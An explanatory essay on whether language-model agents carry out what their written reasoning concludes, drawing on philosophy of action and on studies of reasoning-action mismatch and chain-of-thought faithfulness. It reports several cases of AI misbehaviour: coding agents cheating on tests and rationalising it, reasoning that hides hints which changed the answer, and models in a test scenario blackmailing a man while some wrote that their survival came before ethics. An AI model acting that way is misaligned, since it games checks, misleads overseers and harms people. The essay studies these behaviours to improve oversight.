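# Making Autonomous Agents Carry Out the Actions Their Reasoning Endorses

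## What has to hold between an agent's reasons and its actions

An autonomous agent works towards a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps, without a person approving each one. Many current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, and they usually write out some reasoning before they act. People who build or supervise these agents would like to use that reasoning to predict and explain what the agent does. They can do so only if the agent carries out the action its reasoning recommends, and if the facts behind that reasoning still hold when it acts. Philosophers since Plato have been puzzled that people sometimes act against their own conclusions, and some of their ideas also apply to machines.

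### How a language-model agent takes a turn

A language model only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program that sends it text, reads its output and acts on certain parts. Each turn begins with a prompt, which contains the task, the standing rules, a description of the available tools and a record of earlier turns. The model writes its reasoning and then a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and what to apply it to. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the record as an observation. The next turn's prompt includes the updated record.

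*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes this kind of loop in the agents of Smallville, a simulated world from 2023 whose inhabitants observe, reflect and plan entirely in natural language. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a simpler version in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. Their model receives a small text map containing walls, a key and a locked door. It then writes out its reasoning and outputs one of four moves.

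The model generates the reasoning and the tool call in the same process, one word fragment after another. The reasoning can shape the call because earlier text can influence later text, but nothing in the process forces the two to agree. The model's only contact with the world is also through the observations in its record, which may be wrong or out of date.

### Five steps, and four ways they can fail

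Suppose an agent manages a small company's storage. The disk is nearly full, and the agent's instructions allow it to delete an old backup if a newer one is intact. The old backup is from Monday, and the newer one is from Thursday.

| Step | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed state | The facts the agent took to hold when it reasoned | Thursday's backup exists and passed its integrity check |
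| Reasons, or justification | What the agent gives, before acting, in favour of a particular action | The disk is nearly full, and the rule allows deletion when a newer copy is intact |
| Conclusion | The action that the reasoning recommends | Delete Monday's backup |
| Command | The action the agent actually issues | A tool call that deletes Monday's file |
| Effect | What the command changes in the world | Monday's file is gone and there is free space |

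The live state, unlike the assumed state, consists of the facts that hold when the command takes effect. The deletion is allowed only if its precondition is true in the live state: Thursday's backup must be intact at that point, whatever the agent believed earlier.

The agent may reason badly. For example, the integrity check on Thursday's backup returns an error, but the agent misreads it as a pass, concludes "delete" and deletes. The conclusion followed from the misreading and the action followed from the conclusion. Anyone who compared the agent's reasons with the check result could have caught the mistake.

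An agent may also reason well and then act against its reasoning. For example, it reads an error correctly, writes that Monday's backup is now the only good copy and has to stay, and then issues a call that deletes it. This is a knowing-doing gap, a failure to act on knowledge that the agent has or has just stated.

An agent can also reason correctly from assumptions that are no longer true when it acts. Suppose it confirms at 2:00 that Thursday's backup is intact, the drive holding that backup fails at 2:05, and the deletion runs at 2:06. The agent's reasons were good and the command matched its conclusion. Reading the reasons more carefully would not have revealed the problem, because the system had changed since the check.

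Finally, the agent may report a deletion that never happened. Perhaps the file was locked and the tool returned a success message anyway, or the agent never issued the call but wrote in its summary that it had. The leftover file can cause a problem later, when the next job tries to write to space that was never freed.

Misreading the check, ignoring the conclusion and acting on stale facts all leave the company without a usable backup, so the outcome alone does not show which of these happened. Okcu and colleagues start from the same problem. A bad move in their grid may come from a wrong belief about the current state, a preference for the wrong outcome, or correct information that fails to determine the choice. In three failures they chose as illustrations, the model tried to walk into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked, so better perception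 would not have helped.

### Reasons that justify and reasons that move

"Why did the agent delete the file?" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, in light of which someone acts. A government may have a good reason to tax sugary drinks, namely that the tax will reduce child obesity, but impose the tax because its members hold shares in a firm whose low-sugar drinks would gain from it. Reducing child obesity is still a good reason for the tax, but it isn't what moved them, or isn't all of what moved them.

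Other reasons merely explain an action. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful, and that belief explains the killing. But his own reason for acting is the infidelity itself, which never took place, and nothing justifies what he does.

Philosophers disagree about whether a false but reasonable belief can justify an action. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man orders a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol that looks like one. Objectivists hold that he has no reason to drink it, since only the facts count, while perspectivists hold that he does, given what he reasonably believes. The agent that deletes Monday's backup a minute after the drive fails, still assuming the drive works, is in the same position. A builder does not have to settle the dispute, but does have to ask both whether the deletion was reasonable given the state the agent assumed and whether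 it was right given the actual state, because an agent can pass one test and fail the other.

An agent can have a reason that justifies an action, and perform the action, without acting for that reason. Donald Davidson made this point in 1963, in a passage quoted in Speaks (2004), *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. He argued that an account of reasons therefore has to explain the word "because", and his answer was that the reason must cause the action. Suppose the backup agent writes "Thursday's copy is intact, so Monday's can go", but would have deleted Monday's backup whatever the check had shown, out of a tidying habit it learned in training. Its reasons are good and its command matches them, but they didn't cause the deletion. To find that out, someone would have to change the check result and see whether the command changes too.

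Even causation is not enough. Davidson later imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and who is so unnerved by this wish that he loosens his grip. The wish caused the act and fits it, but he did not let go intentionally. Similarly, an agent could conclude that Monday's backup should be deleted, but name Monday's file in the tool call only because that name has appeared most often in the text. The agent would have made the same call if its reasoning had reached the opposite conclusion but used the name as often.

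An explanation that the agent composes afterwards is even weaker evidence. When asked why it deleted the file, a language model writes new text that fits the record, and it can do this equally well whether or not the account is true. Some of the reasoning that comes before an action may also be written to fit a choice already made. Okcu and colleagues interrupted their model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move on the spot. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through, and nearly always before the model stated a decision, so what it wrote after that point may have been partly a defence of a settled choice. But when the researchers transplanted the opening of the reasoning from one decision into another, the forced choice tended to follow the transplanted text. This evidence, from one mid-sized model in a toy world, suggests that written reasons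 can influence the choice early on but have much less influence later.

### Acting against one's own conclusion

Aristotle writes in *De Motu Animalium*, Chapter 7, that two premises yield a belief in theoretical reasoning, but in practical reasoning they "result in a conclusion which is an action". Someone who thinks that every man ought to walk, and that he is a man, walks at once unless something prevents him. One premise concerns what is good and the other what is possible. For the backup agent, the premises would be that space is worth freeing and that Monday's file is there to delete.

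Scholars dispute how much Aristotle meant by this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) interprets the syllogism as an analogy for what triggers movement in any animal, never meant to set out an agent's reasons, but notes that others, such as Martha Nussbaum, read it differently. Either way, a language-model agent does not fit Aristotle's account. Its conclusion is a sentence and its command is a further piece of text, and the command may fail to follow from the conclusion even when nothing outside the agent prevents it.

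People often seem to fall into that gap too, which is traditionally called weakness of will, or akrasia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) recounts how Davidson defined it for the modern debate in 1970. An agent acts "incontinently" (his word) when it does *b* intentionally, believes that an alternative *a* is open to it, and judges that, all things considered, *a* would be better.

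Two plausible principles together seem to make it impossible to freely and intentionally do what you judge to be worse. The first is that if you judge *a* better than *b*, you want to do *a* more than *b*. The second is that if you want to do *a* more than *b*, and believe yourself free to do either, then you will do *a* if you intentionally do either of them.

Davidson kept both principles but distinguished two judgments. "All things considered, *a* is better" relates *a* to a body of reasons. "*a* is better", without qualification, is a further step. Similarly, a detective may grant that all the evidence so far points to the colonel and still not conclude that the colonel did it. Davidson's weak-willed person sees that his reasons as a whole favour *a*, but he never concludes outright that *a* is better, and he does *b*. He doesn't contradict himself, but he is irrational because he breaks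 what Davidson calls the principle of continence: "perform the action judged best on the basis of all available relevant reasons".

The best-known reply is Michael Bratman's. His character Sam is deep into a bottle of wine although he has to be up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam says he doesn't: "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Sam seems to have reached an unqualified judgment that abstaining is best, and to be drinking anyway. Davidson has to say that this cannot happen. He even holds that the weak-willed agent accepts an outright judgment in favour of the worse act, which, as Tenenbaum notes, many philosophers reject. Bratman's view seems more convincing, at least as a description of what people do.

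### What carries over to machines

*Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues, 2014) applied the idea of akrasia to robots. This idea gives a stricter notion of what counts as a mismatch between reasoning and action. "The evidence on balance favours keeping Monday's backup" weighs the evidence without settling what to do, so an agent that then deletes the file has not quite contradicted itself. To allow a comparison between conclusions and commands, the agent should therefore have to state one definite action. Even a perfectly definite conclusion can fail to produce the act, as Sam's case shows. Davidson's definition also requires that the alternative be open to the agent, so an agent whose call to keep the file failed because of a formatting error has a different problem.

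In the introduction to *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) remarks in passing that the reason with the most causal strength need not be the one the actor thinks best. This may be his most useful remark for people building agents, because they can investigate the two separately in a language model. They can read which reason the text ranks highest and test which inputs change the command.

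The comparison misleads if it implies temptation, because Sam wants the wine and the backup agent need not want anything in that way. *Against Coercion* (2026) points to a deeper difference. Every animal that can plan can also start an action, but a language model can produce a deep analysis and remain entirely passive, so the link between the two abilities is a product of evolution rather than a logical necessity. When a person fails to act on a conclusion, a connection that normally works has lapsed, whereas in a machine the connection may never have existed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes this possibility in its list of possible explanations for a gap between knowing and doing: the model may lack the ability, may have it but not use it unprompted, or may represent the right facts without their being connected to its choice of action. Only the last is much like akrasia,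 and even that need not involve any inner struggle.

Whether a model acts on its own judgment depends more on its training than on anything resembling character. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared what models judged right with what they chose when placed in the situation themselves. Two of the models started from the same weights, the numbers a model learns in its first and largest round of training, but differed in the later training that made them assistants. Meta's version sometimes acted against its own judgment under pressure, while the test detected no such gap in the version from the research institute Ai2.

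Some cases that look like weak will are caused by unclear instructions. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents faced tests that contradicted the written specification. Those that cheated to pass the tests gave justifications similar to those criminologists have collected from human offenders; one called the specification misleading. Five models cheated in 88% of the comparable runs. When the researchers added one sentence saying which requirement came first, none cheated in 280 runs. A supervisor who took the excuses at face value would have looked for a defect of self-control, when the problem was that the instructions gave a goal and a means without ranking them.

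### Why the link matters, and why it is not enough

An agent writes, "Thursday's copy is intact, so I will delete Monday's." If this reasoning governs its next command, a supervisor who reads it can check the premise, stop the command, or correct the rule and expect the behaviour to change. Otherwise, she learns little more than how the agent writes about backups. She may even be worse off than with no reasoning at all, because a sound argument makes her less likely to look at the command.

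But an agent can act faithfully on bad reasons. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn concludes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but cannot bring himself to do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of Davidson have used this example to argue that a person's considered judgment is one more belief, that it can leave out what matters most, and that the weak-willed act is sometimes the wiser one. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar problem in AI models. Having a model reason about the stakes before acting generally moved it back towards what it had judged right, but in scenarios where following a written rule would harm someone absent, such reasoning moved two of the three models tested towards the rule.

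An agent's stated judgment may also be the less informed part of the system. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes the information a system contains, the information it uses to keep or drop its conclusions, and the information available when it assesses those conclusions. An agent may therefore be right to keep a belief it judges unjustified, because whatever keeps the belief in place responds to signs of sound reasoning that are unavailable to the judgment. Agolli does not infer that the judgment should be ignored, since a negative assessment can still be grounds for checking further or delaying. When an agent's conclusion and its command disagree about something as hard to undo as a deletion, checking or delaying seems right whichever of them turns out to be correct.

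Agolli also warns against rewarding agreement for its own sake, since an agent can reach it by making either side worse. The argument is about beliefs and self-assessments, but it also applies to commands. A backup agent trained to make its conclusions and commands match might learn to stop deleting files it had decided to keep. It might equally learn to write "delete" as its conclusion whenever it was going to delete the file anyway. Counting matches would give both behaviors the same score.

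## Measuring whether the command matches the conclusion

To count how often an agent acts on its conclusions, researchers have to compare its commands with those conclusions. The commands are easy to capture, but each conclusion is usually somewhere in a few paragraphs of prose, next to options that the agent considered and dropped. Estimates of how often agents contradict themselves therefore depend heavily on how researchers extract the conclusions.

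### What to record for each decision

The simplest remedy is to make the agent record its conclusion in a separate field, choosing from a fixed list of actions, before it issues the command. The backup agent would reason as usual and then fill in four lines: the result of the integrity check on Thursday's copy, the rule that applies, the action to take, and the file to act on. The list of actions should include doing nothing and asking a person, since otherwise a hesitant agent has to pick an action it did not decide on.

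For the command, the program should log the tool call itself and not rely on the agent's summary.

The builder also needs to define "the same action". If an agent concludes that it should delete Monday's backup but its call deletes Thursday's, the type of action matches but the target doesn't. In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied agents that operate phone apps and counted two actions as the same only if the type and every parameter matched. For most agents, it seems sensible to compare everything that changes the action's effect and ignore differences in form, such as two ways of writing the same file path.

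With these records, the builder can run three checks. The first compares the facts the agent wrote down with the log to catch misreadings. The second applies the agent's stated rule to its stated facts and compares the result with its conclusion. This check needs a rule definite enough for a program to apply, which many real tasks lack. The third compares the conclusion with the command, which a few lines of code can do.

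A single score for the whole chain would hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the agent notes that Thursday's backup is damaged, concludes that it should delete Monday's anyway, and then names a file that does not exist. Monday's backup survives, so a score based on the outcome would count this as a success, although both the conclusion and the command were wrong. Decisions with a missing or unreadable field need to be counted separately, because they are neither matches nor mismatches.

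### A poker table with a reference answer

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, ran these checks on Texas Hold'em poker, where a program can compute a reasonable action for every decision. The figures below come from the paper's second version and differ from those in the first.

In Wang's simulator, the same language model plays all four seats at a table, with different standing instructions for each seat. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands. Every player starts every hand with 10,000 chips, so luck in one hand does not carry over into the next.

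The reference action depends on equity and pot odds. Equity is the player's chance of winning the pot, which the simulator estimates with 500 random simulations. Pot odds are the amount the player must call, divided by the size of the pot after the call. With 50 chips in the pot and 10 to call, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167, so a player who wins more than one time in six gains on average by calling. Wang's fixed rule, which is much simpler than optimal play, is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, call if it is less than 0.05 above them, and raise otherwise.

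One seat was told only to give an action, another was told to play in a cautious but aggressive style, and a third was given a rule about equity and pot odds. The fourth had to think step by step, write its decision on a separate line, and then give the action in machine-readable form. Only this seat produced both a conclusion and a command. Wang compared them twice, first taking the conclusion from the prose with a simple parser that picked the last phrase like "should raise", and then taking it from the decision line.

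| Model | Mismatch, conclusion taken from prose | Replies the prose parser could read | Mismatch, explicit decision line | Replies with a readable line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 51% | 0.7% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 76% | 1.8% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few to score | under 1% | 1.4% | 62% |

The parser caused nearly all of the apparent inconsistency. A player who writes "I should raise if the next card helps, but for now a call is enough" has concluded "call", but a search for set phrases can easily return "raise".

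The low figures have limits too. DeepSeek-Reasoner left out the decision line in 38% of its replies, sometimes because it ended its turn first. Its 1.4% figure covers only the remaining replies, and a builder whose guard depends on that line would have nothing to check in more than a third of cases. The test is also about as easy as it could be. The decision line comes just before the command, so the model only has to repeat a word from it. The line names the action but not the amount, so a raise of 20 chips and a raise of 2,000 would both count as agreement.

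### Where the poker errors came from

To test whether conclusions followed from reasons, Wang had the model in every seat write four labelled lines giving its equity, its pot odds, the rule and its decision. Haiku produced 1,928 complete answers over 150 hands, and 62.1% of them matched the reference action. Of the 653 errors Wang could classify, the model misestimated its equity by more than 0.15 in 37.8%, the decision was close to a threshold in 28.8%, and in 33.4% the model had plausible numbers and the correct rule but drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

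In one of these hands, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It then wrote out the rule, which calls for a raise when equity exceeds the pot odds by more than 0.05. Its equity was far above the resulting threshold of 0.217, but Haiku decided to call because the hand had only "marginal strength against multiple opponents". A check of whether the command matched the conclusion would find nothing wrong, because Haiku decided to call and then did.

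The call may have been reasonable poker. With 50 chips in the pot and 10 to pay, a 42% chance of winning makes calling worth about 15 chips on average, and Haiku correctly noted that it was profitable. The instructions also dictated the wording of the line that stated the rule, so Wang's test measures whether a model applies a rule it was given. A model with sound poker instincts might score worse than one without any. Still, a supervisor who read the first three lines would have wrongly predicted a raise.

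Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5% were in the cautious direction. Wang takes this as a sign of hedging, since a model that could not compare two numbers would err in both directions. To test this, he told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the quality of the hand. Misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, so hedging probably accounts for a good part of them. But the rule may exaggerate the asymmetry. When a player has nothing to pay, the pot odds are zero and the formula requires a raise with almost any hand, so a player who sensibly checks would be counted as too cautious.

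DeepSeek-Reasoner made this kind of error much less often. It accounted for 8.4% of the model's 466 classifiable errors, compared with 51.5% for poor equity estimates. A builder would want to give DeepSeek a calculator and Haiku a firmer instruction, but she could not tell from the overall error rate which model needed which.

Wang also reports that supplying the rule in the prompt did not reliably increase agreement with the reference. This is a poor reason to stop supplying rules, because the prompt's rule differed from the reference's. The prompt allowed the player to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, while the reference usually required a raise, so a player could follow the prompt and still disagree with the reference.

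### When someone has to infer the conclusion

Some agents never state a conclusion separately, so researchers have to reconstruct it. Dong and colleagues gave a second model a phone agent's reasoning, the current screenshot and the history, and asked it which action the reasoning implied. They then compared the implied action and the agent's actual action with the correct one. In 14 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, the reasoning was right more often than the action. Even the largest agents tested, with 72 billion parameters, reasoned correctly but chose the wrong action in more than 10% of steps.

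That is several times Wang's rate, and part of the difference may come from the second model. It sees the screen, so it can work out the correct tap even from vague reasoning and credit the agent with a conclusion it never reached. Dong and colleagues checked the second model against human judges and found high agreement, but they dropped every case that the two judges disagreed on or that either found undecidable, and an inferred conclusion is least reliable in those cases. Some of the 10% is probably real, though, because a phone agent has to turn "press the confirm button" into a place on the screen, and a poker player has no comparable task.

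The choice of judge can change which model ranks first. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) took 10,276 cases in which a model had changed its answer to follow a planted hint, and asked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. A search for set phrases found acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of three language models to catch what the search missed raised the figure to 82.6%, while a single, stricter model found it in 69.7%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models by the panel method and seventh by the strict judge. Much of the disagreement arose because the panel method counted a passing mention of the hint, while the strict judge counted a mention only if the reasoning presented the answer as depending on it.

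A judge's score can also be hard to interpret. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), an earlier study of the gap between reasoning and play, used a language model to rate how consistent players' actions were with their reasoning. The players scored 1.53 to 1.87, compared with 2.0 for professional-style examples. These scores don't show how many actions contradicted a conclusion.

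### The bandit test

An older experiment seems to contradict Wang's. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Gemma 2, a now-superseded family of Google models, on the multi-armed bandit problem. The model faces a row of coloured buttons, each of which gives a random reward around a fixed average that the model does not know. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. Pressing the best button so far gives good rewards now, but an untried button might be better.

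The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, is a standard solution. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) sets out the usual formula, in which each button's score is

average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the current step and *n* is how often the player has pressed that button. The player presses the button with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player learns more about a button. For a button nobody has pressed, *n* is zero and the score is infinite, so the rule makes the player try every button once before it settles on any.

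Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to write down the rule, compute the scores and act on them. They counted the model's reasoning as correct if it gave the right button the highest score, even when the arithmetic was off. 87% of the rationales were correct. Among those, they report, the model took the optimal action only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it took the "greedy" action, the button with the highest score among those it had already tried.

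The paper reports these numbers inconsistently. The 58% in the results section is 64% in the introduction, and the 87% of rationales that were correct is 89% in an appendix. The caption to the results also describes the 87% as the sum of a row, so the 58% and 21% may be shares of all decisions, which would make them about 67% and 24% of the decisions with correct rationales. On any of these readings, the model usually did not choose the button it had scored highest.

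The one full response that Schmied and colleagues print suggests that the agent goes wrong in its reasoning, rather than switching actions at the last moment. After 11 presses, all on blue or green, Gemma 2 computed a score for each button. It put blue at 1.17, where the formula gives about 1.59. It correctly gave the untried buttons an infinite score, and said it would explore them later. Then it wrote, "The button with the highest UCB value is green", and pressed green.

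The conclusion and the command were both green. Comparing the command with Wang's decision line would have shown a match, and checking the step before that line would have shown an error, as in the poker hand. So the two studies probably do not conflict. They give different answers about whether models "do what they say" because Schmied and colleagues compared the command with the scores, while Wang's headline figure compares it with the stated decision.

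The researchers did not record the model's conclusions separately, so one printed response cannot show where its other greedy choices went wrong. Another result is consistent with that response, however. When the researchers made the model try every button at the start, it performed nearly as well as UCB itself. Apparently, the model could act well enough on ordinary scores but put off pressing buttons with infinite ones. Schmied and colleagues then trained smaller Gemma 2 models to explore more, with some success.

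Newer models fail at exploration differently. According to *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mention exploring in 92% of their traces and act on that intention, but how strongly they express it is almost unrelated to how much new ground their choices cover. Giving them a tool that estimated uncertainty strengthened the relation. "Explore" is too vague a conclusion to compare with a command, since a scorer who accepted it would have recorded high agreement even though the models did little useful exploration.

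A model's final output does sometimes contradict its own reasoning. *Answer Thrashing*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes cases in which the model repeatedly wrote 81.0 milliwatts, along with complaints about doing so, although its reasoning had produced 405 or 810. This happens in an estimated 0.01% or so of transcripts. Mismatches may well be more common when the conclusion is a plan that the agent has to follow for many steps. Success at the end does not rule them out, because an agent can reach its goal by chance or from memory without following the plan, as *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out.

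### Knowing what is wrong and still paying for it

In poker and bandit problems, a program can compute the right answer for each decision. In most work it cannot, and an agent that does badly may have misunderstood the situation, or understood it and responded poorly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) introduces a test to distinguish these two failures.

The agent manages stock for an electronics importer over 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden problems can occur, including a congested port, a failing supplier and a shift in demand, and the agent sees only noisy symptoms such as waiting times for ships. Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and takes one, and every unit of unmet demand costs $20. Each week the agent must write its reasons before the simulator accepts an order. A small language model without access to the hidden facts then reads those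 reasons and lists the problems the agent named.

To judge the orders, Deb and Krishnan needed a fair standard of comparison. A reference player that could see the hidden state would beat the agent partly by knowing more. Theirs receives the same weekly readings as the agent, updates the probability of each hidden problem, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest action from a short menu. At the other end of the scale is a simple rule that ignores all symptoms and tops up the stock to a fixed level. An agent's skill score is

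(cost of the simple rule − cost of the agent) / (cost of the simple rule − cost of the reference player)

so 0 means no better than ignoring the symptoms and 1 means as good as the reference. In one run the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, which gives 562/2,169, or 0.26. Each model played 50 such scenarios once.

| Model | Hidden problems named | Mean skill score | Stock ran out, problem named that week | Stock ran out, problem not named |
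|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% | 19% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% | 11% |

The models were about equally good at detecting problems, usually in the week they began, but varied widely in how well they handled them. Two of the models did worse on average than a rule that doesn't detect problems at all.

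Deb and Krishnan call the share of correctly diagnosed weeks that end in a shortage the knowing-doing rate. It reached 34 to 43% in scenarios with long disruptions, but it is a poor measure on its own. Shortages were more common in weeks when the model named the problem, presumably because severe problems are easier to notice, and a shortage may result from an order placed weeks earlier. An agent can also keep the rate low by overspending. Facing a two-week canal closure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more by sea, although 117 were already on the way and demand was about 20 a week.

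It is less clear that these models understood the situation and failed only to act on it. They could name a congested port, but they had only a verbal description of the congestion, while the reference player had the true probabilities of how long it would last. In its worst weeks of the $8,539 run, Claude Sonnet 5 had no stock left. It noted the port delay, counted 104 units in transit as ample cover, wrote that ordering more would only add to an oversized pipeline, and ordered nothing. Many of those units were stuck behind the congestion it had just described. Its order matched its conclusion, but it was wrong to infer that enough stock was coming when the port was blocked.

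If the agent had also been required to state how many units it expected to arrive each week, a program could have caught that mistake before the shelves were empty. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses similar fields in systems where one agent plans and another acts. Each agent reports its goal or action and the facts it assumes are true, in a shared format. The two agents disagreed about the facts at least once in 85% of the failed runs, while the acting agent departed from the plan in 31.1%. Without the same figures for successful runs, the 85% does not show that the disagreements caused the failures, but a record of only conclusions and commands would not have shown the disagreements at all.

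## Testing whether the reasoning produces the action

A backup agent whose commands always match its conclusions may still have chosen each command before writing its reasoning. Its logs would look the same either way, so even a mismatch rate as low as the 0.7% Wang found in poker doesn't prove that the written reasoning had any effect on the actions.

Testing whether an agent's reasoning produces its action requires changing the reasoning, keeping the prompt the same, and checking whether the agent's command changes. Researchers call written reasoning faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer or action. Most of their tests come from work on exam questions, where the model's only action is picking an option.

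### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The best-known early evidence came from changing the prompt instead. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) credit Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) with showing that a model's reasoning can omit planted hints, like those Young used, even when the hints change the model's answers.

How often this happens depends on the model. In *Lie to Me* (2026), which covers the same 10,276 cases as Young, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It also depends on which text a supervisor can see. In 55.4% of the cases in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the hint appeared in the model's working but not in the answer it gave the user, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither.

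Reasoning that omits a hint explains the answer poorly, because it leaves out the source of the bias, but it can still be a cause of the answer. Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a hint had worked and, for each, chose reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted its opening sentences under the same question, with the hint removed, and had the model finish 100 times. The more of the reasoning they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had apparently biased many small steps, such as which fact to recall and whether to double back, and those steps then led the model to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

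Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited the reasoning itself, and many later tests are variants of theirs.

### Cutting the reasoning short

The simplest edit is to cut the reasoning short and make the model answer immediately. Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model this way on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cutting the reasoning after each sentence. The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

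If the backup agent still chooses "delete" when its reasoning is cut off after the first sentence, it did not need the rest to make that choice. The rest may still accurately explain why deletion is right, and even how the model reached that conclusion internally.

When cutting a model's reasoning changes its answer, the missing content may not be the cause, because the cut itself may disturb the model. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak. Removing the second half of its reasoning changed 27.7% of its decisions, while replacing all of the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were towards speaking, which the model, Qwen3-8B, does at almost every opportunity when it doesn't reason. Any disruption seems to push it towards speaking, so the 27.7%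 may overstate how much the second half mattered. The difference of 12.6 percentage points is a better estimate of how much the content of the first half contributed.

The same thing could easily happen with a backup agent that tends to delete files when it doesn't reason. Cutting its reasoning would produce many extra deletions, and a builder might wrongly conclude that the agent had been weighing the evidence.

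### Inserting an error

Lanham and colleagues also replaced one sentence of the model's reasoning with a mistaken version and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The altered sentence used 20% instead of 24%. The model was clearly using the altered text, because it went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and then chose 4.67%.

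When a mistake inserted into the reasoning does not change the answer, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have read the text and caught the mistake. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), the experimenters gave models 400 choices between two actions in simulated household tasks and inserted a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. The original model took that action 81.75% of the time, and a version trained to judge actions took it 28.25% of the time. The trained model had become harder to mislead, which most builders would want, but its reasoning would look less faithful if we counted only how often it followed the inserted argument. Its own reasoning still helped it, since its accuracy fell from 86.50% to 80.75% when it had to choose without reasoning.

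Inserted text can also fail to change a model's action because it is unlike what the model would have written itself. Macar and colleagues used a scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man called Kyle by threatening to expose his affair. Inserting handwritten doubts or ethical objections into the reasoning, or sentences from other models, had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Similar sentences that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. An edit may therefore have no effect because the inserted text was unsuitable, even if the model's reasoning does influence its actions.

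Their alternative is to delete a sentence, let the model continue from that point many times, and delete the idea again whenever it returns. Some models had written that their own survival took precedence over ethics. These sentences were the easiest to get rid of, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. Self-preservation was therefore probably not the motive, though someone reading the reasoning would probably have named it. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect, which is less surprising because "email Kyle about the affair" is nearly the decision itself.

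### Replacing the reasoning with filler

A model does some computation for every word fragment it produces, so reasoning might help only by adding computation. Lanham and colleagues tested this by replacing the reasoning with rows of dots. The dots did not improve accuracy, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit. Rewording the reasoning also made little difference to accuracy, which counts against the idea that its exact wording carried hidden useful information.

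Replacing a model's reasoning with filler tests whether the model can reach the same answer without it. Whether different reasoning would change the answer is a separate question. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested both in five small models on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question type. But on questions about historical anachronisms, where reasoning helped accuracy least, substituting a misleading argument changed more than half of the answers in every model.

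A backup agent like this would choose to delete the file even without reasoning, but would keep it if someone inserted a bad argument for keeping it into the agent's record. A supervisor could steer the agent by editing its text, but she could not learn from the text why it made its decision.

### Swapping in reasoning from another case

Unlike dots, text from another case reads like normal reasoning and recommends a particular action. The experimenter can therefore check whether the agent's action shifts toward the recommended one, not just whether it changes. For the backup agent, she could keep a prompt in which Thursday's copy is intact and paste in reasoning from a day when the copy was damaged. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) includes such a swap in a task where files lock and unlock while the agent works.

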